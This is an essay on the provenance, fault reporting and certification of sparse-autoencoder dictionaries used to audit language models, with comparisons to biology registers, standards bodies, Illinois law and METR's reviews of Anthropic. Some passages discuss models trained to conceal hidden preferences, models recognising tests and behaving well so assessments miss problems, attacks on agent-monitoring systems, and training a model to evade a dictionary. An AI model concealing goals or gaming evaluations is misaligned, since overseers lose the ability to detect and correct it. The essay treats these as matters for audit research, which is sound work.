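The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes software that lets a publisher sign with an existing online account instead of guarding a key for years. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. The user then checks the account name, which helps only if they know the right name and notice an imitation.

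Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle also uses the standard. The October 2025 version of the signing program, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha", meaning its makers considered it unfinished. Most shared dictionaries are on Hugging Face, which lets people sign their uploads but had no stated policy on signing when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it.

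A file with a valid signature can still be faulty, because the signature only shows where the file came from. If Bloom had signed his SAEs for GPT-2 small, the signature would have been valid even though the SAEs failed on long texts. The Texas laboratory could also have truthfully signed every vial of MDA-MB-435 it sent out, since the cells did come from the originator.

### Pinned versions and safe file formats

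Hugging Face stores each set of changes to a release as a *commit* with its own identifier. The name "main" always refers to the latest commit, and a maker can move a name such as "v1.0" from one commit to another. Bandit, a program that checks code for security problems, therefore has a rule, *B615*, that flags any download that doesn't specify a commit. The rule is meant to stop attackers, but makers correcting their own releases are probably a more common problem for audits. Someone who runs a script in June may get a different dictionary from someone who ran it in March, without either of them noticing.

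The example code in the SAELens documentation names a release and an SAE but no commit. SAELens finds many releases through a list inside the software, so the SAELens version can matter too. An auditor should record that version, the commit and the files' hashes, and keep a copy of the files in case the maker deletes them.

Opening a file can also be dangerous. Python's *pickle* format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and a malicious file can use them to run any program on the user's computer. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Hugging Face had scanned most of these files and labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the scans are not foolproof.

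The safer format, safetensors, holds a short description of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers, and cannot store instructions. It is now the default on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A dictionary is only a few tables of numbers, so its maker has little reason to use pickle. Safetensors protects the auditor's computer, but the numbers in the file can still be wrong.

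### What a dictionary's record should contain

The table lists the fields that would prevent errors described in earlier sections and compares them with McDougall and colleagues' release page for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of the 4-billion-parameter chat model.

| Field | Error it helps prevent | On the release page |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights | Using the dictionary on a later model with the same name | Model name only |
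| Attachment point and how layers are numbered | Reading the layer before or after the right one | Place in the layer and approximate depth |
| Normalization and offset | Wrong latent strengths | No |
| Training text | Expecting features that the dictionary never had a chance to learn | No |
| Context length | Using the dictionary on texts that are too long | No |
| Seed and data order | Treating runs with a shared starting point as independent | No |
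| Version of the training code | Overlooking dictionaries affected by a bug found later | No |
| Earlier files and conversions | Repeating a preprocessing step, or missing an inherited fault | No |
| Source and date of the labels | Relying on labels that somebody has since replaced | Refers users to Neuronpedia |

The page also gives widths and target L0 values. It names the wrong model, so even completed fields need checking. Google published some of the information missing from the page in the separate *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, which describes the training procedure and settings. But the paper doesn't come with a downloaded folder, and it covers the whole suite, so looking up a single file in it is inconvenient.

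Conversions deserve more attention than they usually get. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, explain that when they trained the first Gemma Scope SAEs, they rescaled the activations and subtracted the decoder's offset before encoding. After training they built both steps into the weights, so users should supply unmodified activations. For the offset, this relies on the identity

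W(x − b) + c = Wx + (c − Wb)

where W is the encoder's matrix, b is the decoder's offset and c is the encoder's own offset.

Take the earlier latent with direction (0.6, 0.8), a threshold of 1 and a decoder offset of (1, 1), and let c be zero. For the activation (3, 2), subtracting the offset first gives a strength of 2. The converted encoder gets the same result from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 − 1.4. A user who has read how the SAEs were trained might subtract the offset again, which would give 0.6. That is below the threshold, so the latent would stay off. The description of training is correct, but the user also needs to know that the encoder was converted afterwards.

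A record also has to make clear what each entry refers to. Neuronpedia's page for one of these SAEs, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, lists its "Dataset" as a public version of the Pile, a large text collection. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs on text like that used for the first Gemma models. The entry may refer to the text Neuronpedia used to find example passages, but the page doesn't specify this, and an auditor could easily mistake it for the training text. The same page lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as plain ReLU. Somebody who rebuilt the encoder from the activation function entry would leave out JumpReLU's thresholds.

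Neuronpedia records its tests much better. For the label score, the page lists the test text, the context length (128 tokens), the number of latents tested and the seed.

Small teams can also keep good records. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* lists the model, two sources of training text and a maximum context of 8,192 tokens, and links to the training code. It explains that layer L means item L + 1 in the list of activations that a common software library returns, which helps users avoid an off-by-one error. It also says the published files omit data needed only to continue training.

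ctigges's record for a dataset prepared with SAELens (*openwebtext-gemma-1024-cl / sae_lens.json*) lists the software version, tokenizer, source text and context length. It also shows that the text was shuffled, but the seed is blank, so nobody can reproduce the order from this record. The maker of an old dictionary may not know the seed, in which case "unknown" is a better entry than a blank.

### Model cards and bills of materials

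Makers on Hugging Face usually describe a release in a *model card*, a page about a model's intended use, performance and limitations. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that rated these cards and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models were better documented than the 1,000 least-downloaded. A card has room for every field in the table, but it is mostly free text, so a maker can forget a field and software can't easily check the entries against the files.

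An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of a model's components, training data and software. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean explains that it complements a signature and a separate record of how the model was built, and that all three can use the same signed format. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe which model came from which but don't prove it cryptographically.

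A maker could list a dictionary in either format as a small model that depends on a larger one. But neither format seems to have a standard field for the attachment point or for the source of a latent's labels, so each maker would have to invent its own. Maruseac and colleagues say that OMS signatures have a section for custom fields, but that support for it is still to come.

For now, the simplest solution would be for dictionary makers to agree on names for the fields in the table and add those fields to the configuration file that SAELens already stores with each dictionary. Each maker could then sign that file together with the weights.

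### Where users can look for known faults

Neuronpedia, SAELens and Hugging Face do not appear to offer a register of known faults in 2026. Neuronpedia's pages show a dictionary's configuration and, for some dictionaries, test scores, but have no visible place to list faults. The SAELens documentation directs people who need help importing a dictionary to a Slack group, where later users are unlikely to find an old warning.

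Hugging Face comes closest. It checks every file at each commit, as its *Malware Scanning* documentation describes, and displays warnings beside suspicious pickle files. These scans look for dangerous code, so they would miss a shifted label table. People can also report problems on a repository's discussion page, but the owner can turn that page off, and someone who loads the dictionary through SAELens may never visit it.

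### What a fault register would need

Each artifact would need a unique identifier because names can be ambiguous. Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs with different L0 values for the same model, layer and width, so "the layer 12 SAE with 16,000 latents" could refer to any of them. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 24-gemmascope-att-65k* now shows the full path to the source file, including the SAE's L0, which is much more precise. A register could combine the file's hash with a permanent number, like the RRIDs that biologists use for cell lines.

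An entry should describe a specific fault and the conditions in which it occurs, because a dictionary that fails in one use may be perfectly good in another. A hypothetical entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Number 1187, with the hashes of its weights and label table |
| Fault | Every label is one row too low |
| What it affects | The label table from March 3; the weights are fine |
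| Evidence | A script and 50 short texts; two of 50 latents matched their labels |
| Repeated by | Two named people at different institutions |
| Maker's reply | Agrees, and published a corrected table on April 10 |
| Status | Confirmed; corrected version available |

The evidence should be complete enough for a stranger to rerun the test, and should include the hashes of both the model and the dictionary. If the score is poor, the reporter should also include any reference panel result so that others can rule out a mistake in the set-up.

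ICLAC, the committee behind the register of misidentified cell lines, decides on entries by vote. According to its *Terms of Reference* (2022), anyone can report a line, and a member who doesn't respond counts as agreeing. If a member objects, the committee reviews the data. It keeps separate tables for lines with no known genuine stock, lines with genuine stock, lines that need more data, and entries it has withdrawn. A register of dictionaries could use the same categories, with "corrected version available" in place of "genuine stock".

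The maker of a dictionary should have the right to reply to a fault report but not to block an entry. ICLAC's rules give the originator of a cell line no special role, which makes sense for a line from the 1970s, but most dictionary makers can still be consulted and know things that outsiders don't. The first explanations of the GPT-2 small fault, for example, were wrong, and the true one depended on how Bloom had trained the SAEs. The register could publish a report at once as "unconfirmed" and give the maker two weeks to reply before anyone decides whether to confirm it. Waiting two weeks to publish would be fairer to the maker but could leave an auditor relying on a broken tool.

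### The IBEX knowledge base

Biologists already run a similar public collection for IBEX, a method that stains a tissue sample repeatedly with antibodies to map many proteins. *The IBEX Knowledge-Base* (Yaniv, Anidi and colleagues, 2024) describes this collection of reagent tests, which includes failures as well as successes. Contributors submit images or an explanation, and give the tissue, the preparation and other conditions. For example, one scientist recommends an antibody for preserved human tonsil treated with a solution at pH 9, while another reports that a version of it without the attached dye failed in the same tissue at pH 6.

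Each entry names the original contributor, up to five people who repeated the test and agree with the recommendation, and up to five who repeated it and disagree. All have an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. If a new failure would leave more people disagreeing than agreeing, the community discusses it in public before accepting it. The discussion may reveal a missing detail of the method. If it shows that the original work was wrong, the recommendation changes and the two lists of names are swapped.

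Anyone who submits a success, failure or repeat test becomes an author on the next archived version, which others can cite. This is a sensible incentive, since journals rarely publish a failed reagent test. Yaniv and colleagues also deliberately keep the requirements light, accepting a written explanation when the contributor took no pictures. As a result, some entries have much weaker evidence than others.

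The dispute procedure has had little use so far. Yaniv and colleagues mention only a first, recent disagreement. Majority vote is a crude way to settle a technical question, since three people who make the same set-up error would outvote two who don't. For dictionaries, the register should show the names, but rerunning the test should settle the dispute. Rerunning a test is much easier here than in biology, because a second person can run the same script on the same files in minutes, while an antibody test requires tissue, reagents and days of work.

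### Telling people who have already used the artifact

Software could deliver warnings more reliably than a biologist's paperwork does. Whenever a user loads a dictionary, SAELens could look up its hash in the register and display any confirmed fault. Converting a dictionary changes its hash, so this lookup would miss converted copies. If each record also included the hash of the file the dictionary was made from, the software could check that too. It could also alert users of the Gemma Scope 2 chat-model SAEs to a fault in the pretrained-model SAEs from which those SAEs started, although somebody would still have to test whether the fault had carried over.

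This doesn't help with audits already published. Programs can search for affected papers, and biologists have measured how well this works for cell lines. In *Use as Directed?*, Eckmann, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested two programs on 1,500 randomly chosen biomedical papers. One, PCLDetector, picks out cell-line names in the methods section and compares them with the ICLAC Register and another database. It flagged 48 papers, and about 76% of its warnings were correct. It found 74% of the papers that used a listed line.

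The other program, SciScore, issued a warning for only one paper. When people looked up all the cell lines it had extracted, they found 14 papers with listed lines. None of these was a false positive, but they made up only 36% of the affected papers. Combining the two programs was no better than using PCLDetector alone.

The true detection rates could be lower, because people checked the papers on which the programs disagreed but only a sample of 100 on which they agreed. Suppose both programs missed a listed line in about 15 (1%) of the roughly 1,450 papers that neither flagged. PCLDetector's detection rate would then be below 60%, but a sample of 100 would include none of those 15 papers 37% of the time. The curators also treated every use of a listed line as a problem, although some uses are harmless.

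A program with PCLDetector's accuracy is good enough to find papers for a person to check, but not to send warnings automatically. About a quarter of its warnings would be wrong, and it would miss at least a quarter of the affected papers. Dictionaries would be even harder to search for by name, since authors often write only "a Gemma Scope SAE". If auditors gave the permanent identifier in every report, a simple text search would find the affected ones.

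### The burden on small teams

Much of this work can be automated. Training software can write the model name, layer, seed and its own version to a file at the end of a run. An ordinary computer can hash a 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, in a few minutes. It takes a person longer to describe the training text and later conversions, and to answer fault reports.

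Whether that extra work is worthwhile depends on how many people use the dictionary. Suppose it takes the maker three hours, one release in ten has a serious fault, and a good record saves each user five hours of tracing that fault. With 20 users, the expected saving is 0.1 × 20 × 5 = 10 hours, which clearly justifies the work. With two users, it is only one hour, so a student who uploads a dictionary for a class project could reasonably skip the record. These figures leave out the harm from a false safety claim, which could matter far more than the lost time.

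It therefore seems reasonable to expect everyone to provide the automatic fields, and to expect the rest only when somebody wants to use a dictionary in an audit. The auditor could fill in some missing fields, for example by recording hashes and testing the context length of an old dictionary whose maker no longer maintains it. If nobody can reconstruct an important field, the auditor should say so in the report.

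The register also needs people to run it. ICLAC relies on at most 25 voting volunteers, who meet every three or four months and vote by email in between. A register of dictionaries would probably need faster decisions. It would probably also need regular archived copies, like those of the IBEX knowledge base, so that the entries survive if the volunteers leave.

Publishing faults carries a risk that biologists don't face. A developer who wants a dangerous model to pass an audit could read that a dictionary misses certain lies, then train the model to tell lies of that kind. The register could share the test texts for such an entry only with people repeating the test. It should still publish that the fault exists, because an auditor who doesn't know about it may report that a model is honest based on a tool that couldn't have caught its lies.

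## Who could certify an artifact, and what a certificate could claim

A fault register can warn auditors away from a bad dictionary, but a dictionary with no entry may just be untested. A certificate would add a positive statement from a named body. Nobody seems to certify interpretability artifacts yet, so what a certificate should cover and who should issue it are still open questions.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

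| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file is authentic | A matching hash and the maker's signature | Whether the artifact works |
| It fits a named model | A reference panel, passed on that model and kind of text | Whether its latents match features |
| It beats controls | Better scores than dictionaries with random parts | Whether a particular label is right |
| A named latent passed its tests | Miss rate, false-alarm rate and causal effect at a stated threshold | Other latents and other situations |
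| A method detects a class of behaviour at a measured rate | Blind trial audits on test models and clean models | Behaviour unlike the planted kind |

Stronger claims are more useful to auditors but take more work to establish. Checking a hash takes minutes, while a blind trial needs dozens of specially trained models.

Every other claim depends on authenticity and fit, but the rest don't have to be established in order. A latent can pass its tests in a dictionary that barely beats random controls. A good dictionary can also fail to help in a trial, as happened when AuditBench's agent saw latents about programming problems and still missed the cheating. A single grade from one to five would hide both cases, so a certificate should list each claim separately and mark the untested ones "not tested".

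The strongest claim covers the dictionary, its labels and the investigator as one method, rather than the dictionary alone. Replacing the AI agent that reads the labels could change the detection rate as much as replacing the dictionary.

### A specimen certificate

Suppose many companies fine-tune an open chat model called M, and auditors want to check the results with a shared dictionary. A certificate for that use might look like this, with invented figures:

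| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | SAE for the residual stream at layer 20 of M, and its label table, with hashes of both |
| Certified use | Searching chat models fine-tuned from M for a hidden preference that slants their answers |
| Method | A named version of an AI agent, which may hold 200 conversations and look up active latents |
| Conditions | English conversations of up to 8,000 tokens; the fine-tuned model must first pass the reference panel |
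| Preferences found | 30 of 40 with the dictionary (95% range 59 to 87%); 18 of 40 by conversation alone |
| Hardest group | 8 of the 16 models trained not to admit the preference |
| False alarms | 2 of 60 clean models (95% range 0.4 to 12%) |
| Exclusions | Behaviour that needs a trigger; preferences M had before fine-tuning; models trained to evade this dictionary |
| Expiry | When any hash or the agent's version changes, when the register confirms a relevant fault, or after 12 months |
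| Interests | Who did the testing, who paid, and how many earlier versions the maker submitted |

Each of the 40 test models has a different preference, so the results cover 40 behaviours. The overall rate is 75%, but it is 92% for models with no training in concealment and 50% for models with such training. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should use the 50% figure.

The certificate excludes preferences that M already had because the testers planted every preference after the dictionary was finished, so the trial couldn't test for existing ones. Some evidence also suggests that such preferences are harder to detect. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers made one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food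 and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but caught the other model's. Twenty models with secret words showed the same pattern. An SAE may not have this blind spot because it isn't a copy of the model, but a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy and might.

The 12-month limit guards against changes that don't alter any hash. For example, developers might adopt a new training method that makes preferences harder to read, and the trial's test models would no longer resemble the models auditors examine.

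If 10% of models fine-tuned from M had a hidden preference, a clean result from this method would lower the chance that the tested model has one to about 3%. The certificate does not support any broader claim about the model's safety.

### Who could issue it

| Certifier | What it could do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Controls that require retraining, since it has the code and training text | It gains from a good result |
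| An independent laboratory | Blind trials with secret test models | It may depend on developers for money or access |
| A consortium of makers, developers and users | Agree on common tests and share the cost | Members may settle on easy tests |
| A journal or hosting platform | Automatic checks on every submission | It controls only what it publishes |
| A government body | Demand access to closed models | It may be slow and short of specialists |

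Makers have a conflict of interest in certifying their own artifacts, but even honest makers need outside testers. Joseph Bloom could have certified his SAEs for GPT-2 small in good faith without knowing how they performed on longer texts, because only an outside researcher had tested them on those.

A platform such as Hugging Face could run a reference panel automatically whenever someone uploads a dictionary for a model it also hosts. The platform couldn't stop people from getting a dictionary that failed from somewhere else and using it, much as the *International Journal of Cancer* couldn't stop other journals from printing papers it had rejected.

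Government bodies have at least some of the skills needed to certify artifacts, since the UK AI Security Institute ran the trial on sandbagging. But the blue team did poorly in that trial, so even specialists are far from having a method that deserves the strongest kind of certificate.

Dividing certification among several parties seems better than choosing one certifier. Platforms could check authenticity and fit, makers could publish their controls, and independent laboratories could run the blind trials, though someone would have to check the laboratories too.

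### How other fields handle conflicts of interest

YCharOS depends on manufacturers for antibodies, but several arrangements limit their influence. A registered charity, the Agora Open Science Trust, owns the company outright, and its methods and results are free of patents. The programme includes 14 manufacturers, according to Only Good Antibodies, so no single supplier dominates it. A British public funder, the NC3Rs, also helps pay for the work. Some ties remain; for example, one PhD student at Only Good Antibodies collaborates with the manufacturer Abcam.

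YCharOS lets makers choose what to submit, but a laboratory that tested dictionaries wouldn't have to, because anyone can download a public dictionary and test it without the maker's consent.

Accreditation checks the testers themselves. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a laboratory applies for accreditation in specific tests. Assessors from an accreditation body visit, watch the staff carry out those tests and examine the records. The laboratory must validate any method it invented or modified and estimate the uncertainty of its results. Where possible, it must also compare its results with those of other laboratories, often by testing a sample whose contents only the organizer of the comparison knows.

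Under the standard, a manufacturer's own laboratory can gain accreditation if it identifies the pressures on its judgement and shows how it deals with them. An accredited laboratory has therefore shown that it can do the test, but it may still have a stake in the result.

Blind comparisons would suit interpretability. An organizer could send five laboratories ten models, some with planted behaviour and some clean, and publish how each laboratory did. But nobody maintains a stock of secret test models for this purpose, and few people outside the field could act as assessors.

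Product certification separates roles more strictly. Under a related standard, ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier can't design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise on them, and whoever decides on a certificate can't have done the testing. In the joint US and Canadian programme for cryptographic modules, the software and hardware that encrypt data, the manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which sends its results to the two governments, and they issue the certificate. The certificate names the module's exact version and the systems on which the laboratory tested it, and normally lasts five years.

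The manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory could lose customers to a lenient one. The governments reduce that risk by reviewing the results and making the final decision. For dictionaries, a common fund could pay the laboratories and assign the work, so the maker could not choose its laboratory.

### What laws and standards ask of auditors

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in requiring AI audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws without that requirement, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

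To assess compliance, the auditor has to find out whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, and met the act's other duties on assessment and disclosure. An auditor might do this from documents and interviews without examining the model's activations.

Under the act, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the results. The auditor's report has to name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the developer still picks the auditor, and can pick a different one the next year.

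The act requires auditors to describe their methodology, show competence and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it does not require them to validate their own tools. No accepted standard for interpretability tools exists, so the reference to standards and best practices does not currently create that requirement. If a recognized body published a standard, an auditor who ignored it would struggle to claim they had followed best practice.

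The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly announced "our model has no hidden goals" might find it harder to defend the statement as reasonable if nobody had ever measured how often its tool missed hidden goals. This is only a possible reading, and no court has had the chance to consider it.

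Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. Auditors do not yet have to demonstrate that their own instruments work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gave the field roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise. About a year of that remains.

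In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should evaluate them rigorously and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which covers how organizations measure risk.

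| Text | Force | Validation of the auditor's own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Not required; the auditor describes the methodology |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Indirect: evaluations should be valid and reproducible, but the code sets no tests for interpretability tools |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Asks organizations to evaluate how well their own testing methods work, without setting a pass mark |
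| ISO/IEC 17025 | Voluntary unless a law or customer requires it | Required for methods a laboratory invents or modifies |

The one text in the table that isn't about AI has the clearest requirement, but none of the other three makes accreditation under it compulsory. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but that certification covers how the company is organized, so a certified company could still audit its models with a mislabeled dictionary.

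### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe as of July 2026. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

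The reviewers could examine the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into numbered claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, given the results of the company's alignment assessment. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A reader doesn't need access to any model to judge whether such claims support the conclusion.

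Even this limited check was useful. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

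Reviewers with only the written report couldn't rerun an evaluation or test a tool. If part of an alignment assessment relied on a natural language autoencoder, they would have to accept the company's account of how often the autoencoder misses things. METR (2026) raised a related problem in its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how reliably the assessment would detect a real problem. A model that detects it is being tested could behave well and lower that sensitivity.

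The October reviewers also had less material than METR had a year earlier. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

METR has tested some safety tools directly. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which investigators spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A certifier of dictionaries would need the same kind of access, even though dictionaries are not monitoring systems, because a company's report can't include vulnerabilities the company doesn't know about.

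Access has since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The first results, in November, were about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

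With better access in November, the reviewers had much better evidence than in October, but outside readers had to take a large part of it on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred. The October evidence was fairly thin, though readers could see everything the reviewers had written about it.

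A certificate could report a tool's miss rate and the design of its trial while revealing little about how to build a powerful model, so a developer would have a weak case for withholding them. Before testing begins, an access agreement should set the terms for publishing both.

A certifier may also lack independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

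METR's record partly addresses concerns about its independence and staffing. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, which a captured reviewer would probably not have written. METR has also secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing. Neither fact gives it any authority. The Illinois law will at least make audits compulsory, although its rules cover financial interests and not friendships.

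Anthropic wants evaluators to have both expertise and independence. In interpretability these requirements conflict more than in accounting, because the field is small and many of the people who best understand a tool have worked with its makers. Disclosure and blind testing are therefore more realistic safeguards than looking for experts with no ties to the makers.

### Objections to certification

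Makers would tune their dictionaries to the test. This is useful if it improves detection across a wide range of behaviours, but it could also produce a tool that detects behaviours only in the published test models. To guard against this, certifiers can keep some models secret, retire a share of them each year and report results on the secret ones separately.

They also need to publish every attempt. Suppose a method finds half of all hidden preferences, and a maker submits 20 equally good versions of it to a trial with 40 models. If luck affects each version independently, the best one will find about 26 of the 40 on average. The maker could then advertise a rate of 65% for a method whose real rate is 50%.

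A certificate may also give false confidence, because people remember the word "certified" and forget the exclusions. In the October review, METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but METR's main reason was that the models had limited abilities, which could soon change. A short verdict would omit that reason. A certificate should therefore never be a badge, and its shortest permitted form should include the use and the detection rate, as in "finds 75% of planted preferences in models fine-tuned from M".

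Standards also often lag behind methods. Certification of cryptographic modules has often taken so long that manufacturers had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. Interpretability moves faster, and both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed their priorities since SAEs became popular. A standard for building SAEs would soon be useless, but a standard for running blind trials could outlast several generations of tools, because evaluators can use the same test models to score a dictionary, a natural language autoencoder or an agent that only chats. Short-lived certificates and automatic retesting would reduce the delay, though a new blind trial could still take weeks.

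Artifacts for closed models are harder to certify because outsiders can't obtain the activations, and the most advanced models are all closed. Employee-like access shows that a developer can choose to let outsiders in. The Illinois act will entitle auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, but developers may ban copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on their premises. Under those rules, an auditor could test a tool and still leave without the records others would need to check the test. Until that changes, certificates for closed models will depend more on the certifier's reputation than certificates for open models do.

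Finally, large laboratories can afford more testing, which could push useful dictionaries by students and small companies out of audits. The cost per artifact falls quickly if many artifacts share one set of test models. If a set for Model M cost $200,000 to build and 20 artifacts used it, each artifact's share would be $10,000. That is still too much for a student, so public or charitable funders would have to pay for some tests, as they do for antibodies. Auditors should also treat an uncertified dictionary as untested, not bad, since they can run many of the cheaper checks themselves.

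### Certificates compared with published results

The alternative is to follow YCharOS and publish test results without a verdict. One tester can then serve many users, and nobody has to defend a pass mark. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, makes a broader case for this approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because the methods are unsettled and companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather investigators produced and published much more evidence.

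Openness also lets outsiders judge the evaluators. If an investigator announces only a conclusion, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. Cotra admits that evaluators are not this open in practice. In its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code, which anyone repeating the analysis would need.

Her argument is strong for blind trials and tests of single latents. Nobody yet knows whether two laboratories running the same trial would get similar detection rates, so a pass mark of, say, 80% would be arbitrary. The argument is weaker for authenticity and fit, because a hash comparison gives a definite result and anyone can check a reference panel's limits. Platforms could start certifying those two claims now.

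For everything else, testers should publish full results first, and others can then turn them into recommendations for particular uses, as Only Good Antibodies does. An official reading an audit report in Illinois can't be expected to interpret 34 benchmark scores. But the right pass mark depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A method that finds 75% of hidden preferences is very good for generating leads, but an auditor who used it alone to report that a model had none would be relying on a method that had missed ten of 40.
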